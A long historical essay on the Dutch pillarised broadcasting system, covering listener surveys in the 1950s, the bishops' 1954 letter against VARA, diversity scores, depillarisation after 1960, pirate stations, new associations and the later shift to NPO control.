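The division gave Dutch listeners several broadcasters to choose from, but there is much less evidence that it widened the range of views they heard. Only two national stations were on the air at any time. When the national statistics office surveyed listeners in 1953, variety shows had by far the largest audiences, and people in different occupations liked much the same programmes. Some Catholics evidently listened to the socialist VARA as well as their own KRO, since the bishops told them in 1954 to stop listening to VARA regularly.

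### Two stations at a time

*Televisie in de jaren zestig* calls Hilversum, the station AVRO and VARA shared, "left" and Huizen "right". Each large association had a little under a quarter of all airtime, or a little under half of one station's hours. A socialist family that turned on the radio at a random moment would therefore have found VARA slightly less than half the time. The rest of the time, it could usually choose between AVRO on Hilversum and a Catholic or orthodox Protestant programme on Huizen.

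The variety was spread over the week, so how much of it people heard depended on their habits. A household that left the radio on all evening would have heard several outlooks, while one that listened only to its own association would have heard just one.

Some of the variety was duplication, because each large association had to offer a full range of programmes and listeners got several versions of the same kinds of show. Some variety also came from abroad. According to offshoreradio.info, when the associations began national listening research in the 1950s, they wanted to know how many people regularly tuned to foreign stations such as Radio Brussels, the BBC Home Service and the American Forces Network.

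### What people listened to

For the 1930s and 1940s the main evidence is membership figures, which show who paid but not who listened. The first very large survey dates from 1953. The statistics office carried it out for the education ministry, and the results came out in March 1954. offshoreradio.info's *Eerste omvangrijk onderzoek radio belangstelling* (2023) gives these audiences:

| Kind of programme | Listeners |
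|---|---|
| Variety shows | up to 2,750,000 |
| News | 1,300,000 |
| Radio plays | just over 1,000,000 |
| Light music in the evening | just over 1,000,000 |
| Religious broadcasts | up to 350,000 |
| Serious music | up to 140,000 |

The popular variety shows came from different pillars. The statistics office CBS (2022) names *Negen heit de klok* and *Tierelantijnen* on the Catholic KRO, *Showboat* on the socialist VARA and the *Bonte Dinsdagavondtrein* on AVRO. Listeners clearly preferred *Showboat* and *Negen heit de klok*, and had many complaints about AVRO's show.

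These audiences are too large to have come from one pillar each. An average of 2,135,000 people listened to the radio between eight and ten in the evening, and almost 3 million did on Saturdays. A show with 2.75 million listeners must have reached nearly everyone listening at the time. An audience of that size was ten times the KRO's membership in 1950 and thirteen times VARA's, though several people could listen on one membership. The two sources don't give the audience for each show, but if the favourites of the KRO and VARA both came near the maximum, many Catholics and socialists were listening to each other's broadcasters.

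However, they were listening to sketches and songs, so a Catholic who enjoyed *Showboat* was not necessarily hearing arguments for public ownership. Religious broadcasts, where the pillars differed most, had an audience of 350,000 at most, while the KRO and the NCRV together had 515,000 members in 1950. The associations also offered less of what most people wanted than they had before the war. Light music fell from 48% of airtime in 1935 to 27% in 1953, while the spoken word rose from 15 hours a week to 27. Comparisons with other countries suggested that Dutch radio had the most talk in the world. According to offshoreradio.info, most listeners had no interest in the spoken word, but this must mean mainly talks, because news and plays were popular.

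The division may have encouraged so much talk. An association's claim to its own airtime depended on having an outlook to convey, which was hard to do with dance music. But a single national broadcaster that wanted to educate its listeners might also have broadcast a lot of talk.

The survey also suggests that people did not listen very carefully. In many families, especially poorer ones, the older children chose the programmes. This caused few quarrels with their parents, presumably because everyone was only half listening. A father could therefore subscribe to the NCRV but spend his evenings hearing programmes his daughter had chosen on the other station.

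None of this shows how listening differed by religion or politics, because the statistics office grouped people by occupation, from farm workers to managers. Workers listened for about 17 hours a week and managers, who were more selective, for about 10, but their preferences were broadly alike. The office counted Catholic, Protestant and socialist workers together, so the averages could hide large differences between them. *Cijfers over radio en televisie*, a 1963 commentary on a later report by the office, found only small differences in viewing between social groups and slightly more striking ones between age groups. Those groupings could also hide differences by religion or politics.

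### The bishops' letter of 1954

On 30 May 1954, two months after the survey results, the Catholic bishops published a letter on how Catholics should take part in public life. Churches sold it at their doors as a booklet of almost fifty pages. According to Nissen's *Humanisme van het Kruis* (2005), the bishops forbade Catholics to join VARA, the NVV (the socialist trade union federation), the Humanist League or a society for sexual reform. They also forbade Catholics to read the socialist press or listen to VARA regularly. They strongly advised against joining the Labour Party but did not forbid it. Catholics who disobeyed the prohibitions risked losing access to the sacraments.

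The prohibitions filled only the last few pages of the bishops' letter, but the newspapers discussed little else. Many commentators thought the bishops were protecting the established positions of the people who ran Catholic organisations. In 1955 the synod of the Dutch Reformed Church replied with a letter that condemned equating obedience to Christ with a particular political position. The Catholic clergy were also divided, as younger priests had argued before publication for giving individual Catholics more responsibility and an older group had resisted.

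Nissen gives no figures on how many Catholics stopped listening to VARA. VARA grew from 210,000 members in 1950 to at least 385,000 in 1965, so the bishops' letter clearly did not do it serious harm. But nearly all the new members may have been non-Catholics, and some probably joined just for the programme guide. The ban itself suggests that some Catholics had been listening, and because it covered only regular listening, they could still hear an occasional programme such as *Showboat*.

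Accounts differ on how obedient Catholics were at the time. The young Polish priest Karol Wojtyla, later Pope John Paul II, visited the Netherlands in the summer of 1947. He was impressed by the strength of Catholic organisations but found in them a "rather cool and hard unity", with much emphasis on discipline and self-chosen isolation. A 1955 study of the Catholic industrial city of Tilburg found that people still went to Mass on Sundays but increasingly did only what they considered obligatory. It's hard to say whether such Catholics would have avoided VARA. The bishops had now made avoiding it an obligation, but nobody could see them listening at home, whereas their absence from church was easy to notice.

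The bishops withdrew the prohibitions in the mid-1960s, so at most the letter kept some Catholics away from one of the five broadcasters for about ten years. It still shows a weakness of external pluralism. The state had guaranteed VARA its hours, but the rules on airtime did not stop the leaders of another pillar from trying to reduce its audience.

### How closed were the pillars?

Some historians think the usual picture of the pillars exaggerates how separately people lived. Vrij Nederland (2001) traces part of this revised view to local studies that the historian Hans Blom initiated at the University of Amsterdam in 1980. It also describes historians' habit of assigning everyone who wasn't Catholic, Protestant or socialist to a "neutral" pillar. AVRO's listeners are an obvious example.

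The historian van Dam (2011) gives the fullest criticism in *Een wankel vertoog*, where he calls the story of pillarisation followed by depillarisation a caricature. In that story, closed communities held people in until the 1960s and then collapsed. He prefers to describe a slow shift from "heavy" to "light" communities, terms he takes from the sociologists Jan Willem Duyvendak and Menno Hurenkamp. A heavy community has many social obligations and a dense web of organisations, and claims a large part of its members' identity. A light community is based on a few shared characteristics, and its members can easily belong to other communities.

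The communities were never equally closed. Unlike the Catholics, the social democrats did not found their own schools. After the war they dismantled some of their organisations, and the ties between VARA, the newspaper *Het Vrije Volk* and the unions loosened. By 1959 the sociologist Jakob Kruijt thought there was no longer a socialist pillar. VARA still had the same claim to airtime as the KRO, although the community behind it was by then much less closed.

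Van Dam also argues that radio and television themselves opened up the communities by informing people about the views of others as well as those of their own group. In a later essay in *Achter de zuilen*, van Dam (2014) objects to the familiar image of a temple resting on four pillars because it suggests a static society.

His argument is a persuasive warning against inferring how people lived from how their organisations looked. The 1953 survey supports his point that five separate broadcasters do not imply five separate audiences. It supports him less well on people's views, since the programmes that people of all kinds enjoyed had little to do with anyone's convictions. His evidence is also mostly from after 1945, so the pillars may have been more closed in the 1930s. The bishops' letter shows that some leaders were still trying to keep them closed in 1954, even if they did so because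 people had started to look outside their own pillar.

The value of the division depends a good deal on whether he is right. The more closed the pillars were, the less variety each listener heard, however many broadcasters there were. If listeners never crossed over, a Catholic would have heard only the KRO and a socialist only VARA, and each might have heard a narrower range than on one impartial national station. Lijphart might not have minded, since he thought limited contact between the groups helped keep the peace. But for someone who values the division because it exposes people to different views, it worked only to the extent that listeners crossed over. They certainly did so more once television arrived, when viewers watched whatever was on, as museum.tv's *The Netherlands* notes.

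### Scoring the division of 1930

Media scholars in the Netherlands distinguish between reflective and open diversity. Output has reflective diversity if it matches the make-up of the audience, and open diversity if each view gets equal room. Suppose 90 people in a village of 100 want a new bridge and 10 oppose it. A local paper with full reflective diversity would give the opponents a tenth of the space, while one with full open diversity would give them half.

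A simple way to score both is to add up the gaps between the actual shares and the ideal ones:

- Reflective diversity = 1 − ½ × the sum of the gaps between each group's share of airtime and its share of the audience
- Open diversity = 1 − ½ × the sum of the gaps between each group's share of airtime and an equal share

The sum is halved because each excess hour one group has is an hour another group lacks. A score of 0.80 then means that 20% of the airtime would have to move between groups to reach the ideal.

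For 1930, membership can serve as a proxy for the audience. The calculation below gives each large association 23.75% of the airtime and, for simplicity, assigns the VPRO all of the 5% for small broadcasters.

| Broadcaster | Members | Share of members | Share of airtime | Gap to share of members | Gap to an equal fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 180,000 | 44.0% | 23.75% | 20.3 | 3.75 |
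| KRO | 80,000 | 19.6% | 23.75% | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| NCRV | 70,000 | 17.1% | 23.75% | 6.6 | 3.75 |
| VARA | 70,000 | 17.1% | 23.75% | 6.6 | 3.75 |
| VPRO | 9,000 | 2.2% | 5% | 2.8 | 15 |
| Total | 409,000 | 100% | 100% | 40.5 | 30 |

Reflective diversity is therefore about 0.80 and open diversity 0.85. AVRO accounts for half of the shortfall in reflective diversity, and the VPRO's small share accounts for half of the shortfall in open diversity.

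The two ideals conflict. Dividing the hours by membership, as AVRO's supporters would have liked, raises reflective diversity to 1 but lowers open diversity to 0.76. Giving each of the five broadcasters a fifth of the hours raises open diversity but lowers reflective diversity, and would have given 9,000 liberal Protestants as much time as AVRO's 180,000 members. The minister's decree was a compromise between the two ideals, though there is no sign that he saw it that way.

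The score also reflects the large associations' memberships becoming closer in size. Considering only these four associations, with equal hours, the score for reflective diversity is 0.80 in 1930 and 0.95 in 1950.

The answer depends on whom one counts. Judged by membership, the Catholic broadcaster KRO had slightly too much airtime in 1930. But Catholics made up 38.5% of the population in 1947, and by that standard its share of less than a quarter of airtime was far too small. Adding a sixth group with no airtime, such as the revolutionary socialists, lowers open diversity in 1930 from 0.85 to 0.72. In *Media Diversity*, a collection of views from an expert meeting in Nijmegen in December 2004, d’Haenens, van der Wurff and colleagues describe how the Netherlands has since changed from a country divided by politics and religion into a multi-ethnic one, which makes diversity harder to define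 and measure.

These scores measure how hours were allocated, not what the programmes contained. Both would have been the same if all five broadcasters had played the same dance records all day. The Control Commission could cut a VARA talk heavily without changing the scores, because the hours still belonged to VARA. German censorship in the summer of 1940 would also have barely changed them, as long as the associations kept their relative shares.

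The scores also don't measure what people chose to hear. In *Supplying and Viewing Diversity*, van der Wurff (2004) found that supply and use can differ considerably in television. He argues that since the late 1980s Dutch viewers had used their growing choice of programmes to put together a diverse selection from a less diverse supply. Radio listeners in 1953 seem to have done roughly the opposite, since the associations offered talks, worship and serious music but most listeners wanted a variety show.

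*Responsive diversity* (2020), an article on news, calls the reflective standard obsolete. It proposes that journalists give all opinions equal room and also respond to citizens' concerns by putting information into perspective. This requires much more of journalists than dividing airtime does, and no airtime decree could guarantee it.

### Counting topics in newspapers

*Public Broadcasting and Topic Diversity in The Netherlands* (2022), a study from Utrecht University, comes closer to measuring what separate broadcasters contribute. It covers the 2017–2018 television and radio season, when the system had eleven public broadcasting associations. The researchers searched 263,476 Dutch newspaper articles for mentions of the associations' programmes. They reasoned that a programme mentioned in a newspaper has contributed something to public debate, and that the surrounding article shows what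 the debate was about.

The researchers then used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. They might label a group containing "hospital", "nurse" and "patient" as health care, for example. The method treats each article as a mixture of such topics. This let them see how wide a range of topics went with each association's programmes, and whether an association had a distinct role within its own characteristic set of topics.

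The researchers concluded that their results support the idea behind the Dutch system, that having separate associations produces diversity. This is probably the best evidence for the system, because it concerns what broadcasters added to public discussion, not just how many hours they had. However, the researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it has some clear limits.

The method measures only what newspapers picked up, so it misses programmes that journalists ignored, however original they were. It also measures topics, not opinions. If two associations had made programmes about euthanasia, one in favour and one against, the method could have placed both under the same topic and missed the kind of difference for which the pillars wanted their own broadcasters. The data cover a single season, long after most people had stopped living within a pillar, so they are weak evidence about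 1930 or 1953.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with a single national broadcaster. Such a broadcaster, with eleven departments, one for religion, one for young people and so on, might also have produced eleven distinct sets of topics. To show that separate associations widen the range of topics, researchers would have to run the same analysis on a country where one organisation makes all the public programmes.

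## Why did the broadcasters drift from their pillars after 1960?

The broadcasters drifted from their pillars for several reasons that reinforced one another. Programme makers began testing the limits in the late 1950s, when few homes had a television. In the 1960s television gave them a national audience, churches and parties lost some of their influence over people, and commercial stations at sea drew many listeners and viewers. New rules in 1965 admitted new broadcasters and tied airtime to membership. The membership figures hardly show this depillarisation, since the five old associations grew from 1.1 million members in 1950 to 2.5 million in 1975.

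### One channel for everyone

Philips pressed for television, as it had for radio, because it wanted to sell sets. Official broadcasts began on 2 October 1951. The five associations formed a joint foundation, the NTS, and filled three hours a week between them. Supporters of a national broadcaster hoped that television would break open a closed society (Luykx and Slot, *Een stille revolutie*, 1997). They lost again in March 1955, when the lower house left programming to the associations.

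Hardly anyone in the Netherlands watched television in the mid-1950s. *Televisie in de jaren zestig* counts 26,000 registered sets in 1956 and 585,000 in 1960, when a fifth of households had one. More than half had one by January 1964, and nearly 80% by early 1968.

The Netherlands had only one television channel until October 1964, so, according to museum.tv, everybody watched everything and television helped to weaken the pillars. A Catholic family that disliked VARA could switch its radio from Hilversum to Huizen, but on television it could only turn off a set that had cost several hundred guilders, and few people did so. In research from the early 1960s, 87% of the television audience watched on an average weekday evening, and about a third of set owners watched every programme once they had sat down.

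*Televisie in de jaren zestig* rejects this explanation because radio listeners had never kept to their own broadcaster and so did not need television to introduce them to others. The objection is good but not decisive. Radio listeners seem to have crossed over mostly for variety shows, and they could avoid the rest. Television had a single channel, so viewers who watched another pillar's comedians also got its current affairs programmes.

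The dates are a bigger problem for the single-channel explanation. The second channel opened only nine months after the count that found televisions in more than half of households. The period when most homes had a television but no choice of channel may therefore have been quite short. However, van der Heiden and Brand write in *De entree van de sterke mannen* that viewers could still receive only one Dutch channel in March 1965. Perhaps many sets could not yet pick up the second.

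Television probably did more to loosen the pillars once its programmes became less deferential to pillar leaders. In the 1950s the associations treated their own pillar's leaders with great respect and often rehearsed live interviews beforehand. A Protestant who watched a flattering portrait of a Catholic politician had little reason to doubt his own leaders.

It could also bring the country together without any argument. In November 1962 AVRO broadcast for 23 hours to raise money for a village for disabled people near Arnhem. It collected more than 21 million guilders, and 85% of households watched or listened. Some commentators compared the mood at the end to the day of the liberation. Catholics could take part without giving up any belief, but they were joining an event that no pillar had organised for its own members.

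### Programme makers and their boards

The first television makers were mostly radio people, whom the associations sent to the BBC for a three-week course. Back home they spent their evenings discussing the new medium together and paid no attention to the pillars. The associations' boards still cared a great deal about the pillars. Jaap Burger, the leader of the Labour Party in the lower house, chaired VARA, and an Anti-Revolutionary member of parliament chaired the NCRV.

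The boards also had to restrain their programme makers. After the war, the associations promised to observe the pre-war ban on undermining religion or authority, rather than submit to advance censorship of radio again. The arrangement worked as long as programme makers accepted it, but a minister had little legal power to act if they did not.

An early clash came on 31 August 1957, the birthday of the former queen, Wilhelmina. The VPRO made that evening's national programme, *Dag Koninginnedag*, under the journalist Jan Vrijman. It mixed songs and old film with interviews about the less festive side of her reign. Vrijman had invited a mutineer from De Zeven Provinciën, the warship whose mutiny had led to tighter radio rules in 1933. The NTS kept him off the air after a ministry official warned that the man held a post in a communist union federation, and another mutineer appeared instead.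 The last governor-general of the Dutch East Indies, who had opened the broadcast with birthday wishes, watched in the studio and called it a poisoning of the people.

Nearly all the newspapers condemned the programme. The NTS promised that makers of national programmes would in future submit a summary six weeks and a script three weeks in advance. The political scientist Hans Daudt later compared the timing of the complaints and concluded that viewers had probably become indignant only after the ministry and the press had. If he is right, the leaders of the pillars were more easily shocked than viewers were.

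A quarrel over films the year before had shown that the press would not always take their side. In November 1956 a Catholic state secretary forbade VARA to show an Italian film about adultery, then a French comedy on a similar theme. This time the newspapers attacked the government for behaving like a nanny in people's living rooms. By January the state secretary had agreed to let the associations choose their own films, as long as they showed those unsuitable for children after nine in the evening.

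Luykx and Slot see the beginnings of depillarisation in these incidents. They argue partly against the sociologist Ellemers, who credits a new generation, the "secondary elites", with breaking the old rules of decency at the start of the 1960s. The incidents suggest an earlier start, but the boards still had the upper hand in 1957.

In November 1963 VARA started a satirical programme modelled on the BBC's *That Was the Week That Was*. After the first broadcast a leading member of VARA's board doubted whether it should continue. The third broadcast, on 4 January 1964, included a sketch that described television addiction in the language of the Bible. The sketch caused a national row, with sincere complaints from religious viewers and anonymous threats. VARA's board considered ending the programme but only expressed regret that viewers felt hurt. Bishop Bekkers of Den Bosch was among those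 who defended the makers, although ten years earlier the Dutch bishops had warned Catholics against listening to VARA regularly.

The boards could still stop a programme that involved their own side. On 19 March 1966 a film-maker recorded a fight between police and visitors to an exhibition in Amsterdam. The joint NTS news declined to show the film, but VARA's current affairs programme broadcast it the same evening. In this case dividing television worked as its supporters had hoped, because one editor's refusal did not keep the film off the air. Amsterdam's Labour mayor, Gijs van Hall, then gave an emotional interview on VARA. On 30 March VARA's leaders cut a parody of him from the satire programme, and the entire editorial team resigned.

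The conflict changed the VPRO itself. In 1967 it asked a group of experimental artists to make a youth programme, *Hoepla*. They broadcast uncut interviews with drunken soldiers on leave, and a nude model appeared several times. The prime minister complained of bad taste, but the government found no legal grounds for prosecution. The VPRO's leaders cancelled the fourth episode in January 1968, which set off a crisis on the board. Later that year a majority at the members' meeting voted to cut the association's ties with its church origins. The association dropped the full stops from its initials, so that VPRO became just a name. By 1975 Hemels could describe it as a left-wing, almost avant-garde circle of just over 100,000 intellectuals.

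The KRO changed more quietly. It rewrote its statutes in 1963, before the rise of its commercial television competitors. It still professed the Catholic faith, but its stated aim was now to develop, inform and entertain listeners and viewers in general. Hemels describes a shift from a broadcaster by Catholics for Catholics to one made mainly by Catholics for the whole country. In 1965 a writer in Hollands Maandblad thought the KRO had only begun to secularise.

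The programme makers best explain when the drift began, but they explain less well why it succeeded. Vrijman's programme led to stricter supervision in 1957, while VARA's satire survived a much larger row less than seven years later. Something had changed among viewers, bishops and board members in the meantime, and the makers cannot have caused all of it.

### Fewer believers, more money

Secularisation and rising incomes are the broadest explanations. People who no longer looked to a church for guidance had less reason to want a broadcaster that provided it. People with more money depended less on their movement for help, education and a cheap evening out. Both explanations are plausible, but broadcasting figures allow only a rough test of them.

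Secularisation can explain only part of the drift. If it were the main cause, the religious associations should have suffered more than the socialist VARA. Between 1965 and 1970 the liberal Protestant VPRO lost 30% of its members and the Catholic KRO 9%, compared with 3% for VARA, but the orthodox Protestant NCRV lost only 1%. The VPRO had already lost 67,000 members in the ten years before 1965, so *Hoepla* did not start its decline. The association began to grow again after it broke with its church origins. VARA had no church ties, yet it moved away from its pillar at least as visibly as the KRO did.

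The effect of rising incomes is hard to separate from that of television. A set cost about 750 guilders in 1952, and museum.tv lists the price relative to wages among the reasons television spread so slowly in the 1950s. The share of households with a set quadrupled between 1960 and 1968, presumably in large part because incomes rose. Prosperity may have weakened the pillars directly, but it also let people buy the sets on which they watched the satire.

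### Stations at sea

On 25 April 1960 Radio Veronica broadcast its first programme from a Panamanian-flagged ship in the North Sea. It had no members and no outlook to convey, which was a relief to listeners who wanted pop music. The associations did not respond until October 1965, when a third national station, Hilversum III, began to compete with Veronica.

Commercial television followed in August 1964, when the Reclame Exploitatie Maatschappij (REM) began broadcasting as TV Noordzee from a platform it had built off the coast, outside territorial waters. That June, its 99-metre mast was forecast to reach 80% of Dutch television owners (offshoreradio.info, *Sneller dan verwacht*, 2023). The government quickly shut the station down, but TV Noordzee had already shown that a company outside the pillars could make television that people liked.

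The pirates cannot have started the drift, since *Dag Koninginnedag* came before all of them and the KRO had changed its statutes before REM went on the air. But Veronica and REM showed listeners and viewers that the five associations were not the only possible broadcasters. Rebellious programme makers could not have shown this, because they still worked for one of the five. Politicians now had to explain why the law kept everyone else out.

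Veronica also kept its following for a long time. When a new law threatened it, supporters marched in The Hague on 18 April 1973. Newspaper estimates ranged from a few tens of thousands to almost 150,000, and some people assumed it was the largest demonstration in Dutch history. offshoreradio.info's *Demonstreren voor je eigen radiostation* points out that they had forgotten AVRO's protest of 1930. Both crowds wanted popular radio without a religious or political message, and both times the government went ahead anyway. Veronica left the air on 31 August 1974 and entered the public system as an association the following year.

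### The cabinet that fell over broadcasting

The government had shut down REM without deciding who should be allowed to broadcast instead. Victor Marijnen's cabinet, a coalition of the Catholic People's Party, the Anti-Revolutionaries, the Christian Historical Union (CHU) and the liberal VVD, could not agree, and it fell on 26 February 1965. Three days later Marijnen had to attend a televised debate in the lower house. Because his ministers were divided, he refused to speak and had the speaker announce that he would be silent. Viewers watched the opposition attack him while he looked at the table.

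van der Heiden and Brand reconstruct the attempt to save the coalition from the diary of Norbert Schmelzer, the Catholic leader who led it. The VVD wanted membership to stop being the only test for admission. It also wanted newcomers to get a channel of their own and eighteen hours a week, when the large associations had seven and a half. The Catholics and Anti-Revolutionaries would not accept this. After a meeting that lasted into the early hours of 12 March, Schmelzer gave up. The parties had come close on how to share advertising money and how the associations should work together, but not on who could enter or how much time they would get.

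Almost nobody wanted new elections, although they were the obvious alternative. Most of the population had supported TV Noordzee, so an election about broadcasting would probably have helped the VVD. The religious parties and Labour preferred to protect the existing associations, and they formed a new government without an election. This is strong evidence that the division of broadcasting now depended more on party leaders than on public demand.

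Jo Cals, the Catholic former minister who negotiated that government, insisted on settling broadcasting before anything else. The CHU's leader, Henk Beernink, would not commit himself in advance. He had a personal reason, since he sat on the board of a would-be broadcaster that opposed the plan. The CHU dropped out, and the Catholics, Labour and the Anti-Revolutionaries agreed within days.

Cals's plan already contained the three membership classes of the 1967 law. Newcomers could start with 10,000 members, which later rules raised to 15,000. The system also allowed advertising. The liberals thus got newcomers and commercials, while the pillars' parties kept the membership test and kept commercial companies from running their own stations.

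The highest threshold, 400,000 members, suited the three parties well. In 1965 the Catholic KRO had 567,000 members, VARA 485,000 and the NCRV 465,000. AVRO, which was closest to the liberals, fell just short with 385,000. The negotiators may have chosen 400,000 for this reason, or simply because it is a round number. AVRO's shortfall may explain why it was interested in a merger two years later.

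### TROS and the EO

The entertainment broadcaster TROS grew directly out of REM. After REM lost its platform at sea, the new rules required it to become a non-profit body with members. TROS had about 60,000 members in March 1966, received its licence in May and started broadcasting in October. By 1975 it had 600,000 members and had been in the highest class since autumn 1974. Hemels writes that such a broadcaster would have been unthinkable before 1965. TROS existed to offer as much entertainment as possible and did not require its members to hold any particular belief.

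The other associations now had a rival for the same viewers, and under the rules its growth could reduce their airtime. On paper, four class A associations sharing time with two in class C would each get 5 of 22 parts, or 23%. Once TROS had risen to class A and the evangelical EO had entered class C, each class A association would get 5 of 27, or 19%. An association could therefore lose airtime without losing any members. Every director could see this risk, even though the minister did not apply the ratio strictly.

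The associations responded by making more popular programmes, hoping that some viewers would subscribe to their guides. museum.tv describes a growing number of talk shows, situation comedies and American series, and an almost commercial competition for audiences. Critics called this "Trossification" (*vertrossing*). In *Treurbuis of ‘verantwoord divertissement’*, Valster (2020) more cautiously treats the word as a hostile label for alleged superficiality.

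Valster's caution seems right, because the KRO and VARA were already running the country's most popular variety shows in 1953. Hemels also thought that people were too quick to blame the membership rule for the pursuit of large audiences. He saw depillarisation as a separate cause. A Catholic broadcaster that no longer knew exactly what it had to tell Catholics would probably have made lighter programmes even without a rival. TROS made that choice more urgent, and its success made it harder to argue that viewers wanted something else.

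Conservative Protestants founded the EO because they considered the NCRV too progressive. It received a licence on 1 April 1970 and had 141,000 members by 1975. Some believers still wanted a broadcaster of the old kind after the NCRV drifted, and the open system allowed them to have one. A simple loss of faith therefore does not easily explain these years.

The NCRV grew from 459,000 members in 1970 to 488,000 in 1975, so the EO did not obviously take its members. Many families may have belonged to both, or the EO may have attracted people who had never joined the NCRV. But the EO did influence the NCRV, which, according to Hemels, began to take more account of the different currents within Dutch Protestantism after the EO's success.

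Conservative Catholics tried the same thing but could not find enough members. One likely reason is that the KRO still had the bishops' approval, whereas unhappy Protestants did not need anyone's approval to start a new broadcaster. In February 1975 the bishops praised the KRO, especially for how seriously it took its Catholic identity, although the conservative bishop of Roermond had turned away from it.

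### More members, weaker pillars

The membership figures Hemels collected, given in thousands, look at first like evidence against depillarisation. The earliest figure for TROS dates from March 1966.

| Association | 1930 | 1950 | 1955 | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 180 | 285 | 312 | 385 | 807 | 827 |
| KRO | 80 | 275 | 439 | 567 | 516 | 542 |
| NCRV | 70 | 240 | 362 | 465 | 459 | 488 |
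| VARA | 70 | 210 | 378 | 485 | 471 | 493 |
| VPRO | 9 | 120 | 227 | 160 | 112 | 144 |
| TROS | – | – | – | 60 | 255 | 600 |
| EO | – | – | – | – | – | 141 |

All the old associations had more members in 1975 than in 1950, and the KRO had almost twice as many. Over the same period, people left their pillars' parties in large numbers, VARA's staff mocked religion and the VPRO stopped being a church broadcaster. Membership therefore seems a poor measure of loyalty to a pillar, since by that measure the KRO should have shrunk sharply.

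Most of this growth came early. The KRO, the NCRV, VARA and the VPRO together had 845,000 members in 1950, 1.41 million in 1955 and 1.68 million in 1965. Membership then stayed level, at 1.67 million in 1975, while the number of households grew, so the four broadcasters' members made up a shrinking share of the country.

Between 1965 and 1975 the system gained about 1.17 million members, and AVRO and TROS, neither of which had grown out of a religious or socialist community, accounted for 1.04 million of them. The four associations that had grown out of such communities saw their share of all members fall from 81% to 52%. Depillarisation does show in these figures, but mostly in which broadcasters new members joined.

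The number of people who belonged to the old associations out of conviction probably fell by more than the stable membership totals suggest. From 1969, guide subscribers counted as members, which should have raised the totals, yet the KRO, the NCRV and VARA all had slightly fewer members in 1970 than in 1965. This inference doesn't hold if the associations had already been counting subscribers in much the same way.

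AVRO shows most clearly that people could join an association without sharing its outlook. Its merger with the foundation behind the magazine *Televizier* helped to more than double its membership in five years, but there is no sign that half a million people had become liberals. TROS also benefited from its programme guide, which for years was the smallest and cheapest. Hemels writes that at most 45% of subscribers to such a guide actually read it; the rest presumably only looked up programme times.

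Opinion polls support the same conclusion. In a 1972 survey of adults by NOS, the broadcasters' joint body, 22% chose TROS, which had 11% of all members that year, and 15% chose AVRO, which had 29%. The trial election of 1974 produced a similar gap for both. Two polls are limited evidence, but they are unlikely to have erred in the same direction by chance.

The allocation rule cannot have caused the drift, because airtime did not depend on membership until December 1965. By then the KRO had new statutes, VARA had broadcast its satire and a cabinet had fallen. The rule probably did hasten the decline after 1965. It rewarded an association for every reader who wanted a cheap programme guide, up to the top threshold, and gave it nothing extra for keeping a smaller group who shared its convictions. Associations that wanted to stay true to their pillars still had to compete with TROS for subscribers.

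The rule also kept the old associations in place after much of their social basis had gone. The KRO, for example, was still well above the top threshold in 1975, but broadcasting elections would have given it a much smaller margin. In the 1974 trial vote it won 12.6%, barely above the 12% that the proposal required for the highest class.

Keeping the fixed shares of 1930 might have spared the KRO and the NCRV some of the competition for viewers. But it would have left TROS and the EO, which together had 741,000 members by 1975, without any airtime, and the government would have had to justify to them reserving all airtime for associations backed by fewer and fewer believers.

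## Why is membership now to be abolished as the basis of the system?

The Dutch government wants to abolish the membership requirement because it considers member numbers a poor test of which groups deserve a broadcaster and thinks competition for members keeps the broadcasters from working together. A draft law of 11 September 2026 would merge the associations into four broadcasting houses from 2029. After that, the number of members would no longer determine which groups gain or keep a place. By 2026 members already mattered much less than in the 1970s. Commercial television had ended the associations' monopoly, and the NPO, the central body that coordinates Dutch national public broadcasting, had taken over their schedule and much of their budget.

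### Commercial television by way of Luxembourg

On 2 October 1989 RTL-Véronique started broadcasting in Dutch from Luxembourg. Dutch law still kept commercial companies out of television at home, but cable networks could relay foreign channels, and most Dutch households had cable. In 1964 the government had shut down REM, a similar venture on a platform in the North Sea, but it could not do that to a company in another member state of the European Community. The channel, soon renamed RTL 4, became the most watched in the country within a few years.

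A second company, TV10, had a similar plan. Just before its launch, the media regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, decided that TV10 was a Dutch broadcaster using a Luxembourg address to avoid Dutch rules. Cable networks therefore could not carry it, and the channel did not open as planned.

These disputes reached the European Court of Justice, which had to decide how far the Netherlands could protect its system against services from other member states. Four rulings settled most of the question.

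| Ruling | Dutch rule at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Gouda*, 25 July 1991 | Cable networks could relay foreign programmes with advertising aimed at Dutch viewers only on strict conditions, for example that all the advertising revenue went into programmes | Struck down |
| *Commission v Netherlands*, 25 July 1991 | The same conditions, and a duty on Dutch broadcasters to have all or some of their programmes made by a Dutch production company | Struck down |
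| *Veronica*, 3 February 1993 | A public association could not invest in, or help to set up, a commercial station abroad that was aimed at the Netherlands | Allowed, if necessary to keep the system pluralist and non-commercial |
| *TV10*, 5 October 1994 | The regulator could treat a station as Dutch if it had settled abroad to avoid Dutch rules and broadcast mainly to the Netherlands | Allowed |

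In *Gouda* the Court accepted the purpose of the Dutch system, holding that a country could restrict trade in services to protect the freedom of expression of its social, cultural, religious and philosophical groups. But it saw no necessary link between that purpose and how a foreign broadcaster was organised. The Netherlands could secure pluralism by regulating its own broadcasters. The Court also found that the advertising rules partly served to protect the income of the STER, the foundation that sold advertising for the public system.

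So the Netherlands could keep its associations but could not protect them from competitors abroad. The two later rulings favoured the government but had little practical effect, because Dutch law had allowed domestic commercial television since the early 1990s. Veronica, a former pirate station, had become a public association and then helped prepare RTL-Véronique. In 1995 it left the public system to become a commercial broadcaster.

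None of the rulings changed the membership requirement, but it now applied only to broadcasters making television with public money, rather than to anyone who wanted to make Dutch television.

### From hours of their own to slots in the NPO's schedule

The 1967 law entitled associations with a large membership to a number of hours of airtime, which they could fill largely as they liked. They gradually lost that right.

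For a long time, and still in 2006, each association had a home channel that it shared with the same few other associations. The NPO then introduced a schedule in which any association could in principle appear on any channel, and slots were assigned to programmes rather than associations. In 1975, the evangelical EO could have broadcast a series about prisons in its own hours. Today it would have to persuade the NPO, which decides the budget, channel and time slot.

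The associations lost control of money in much the same way. In 2000 general taxation replaced the fee households paid for their radios and televisions. The associations kept a guaranteed budget, but the NPO distributed a growing share of the programme money according to what it wanted for the schedule. By the mid-2010s that share was about half.

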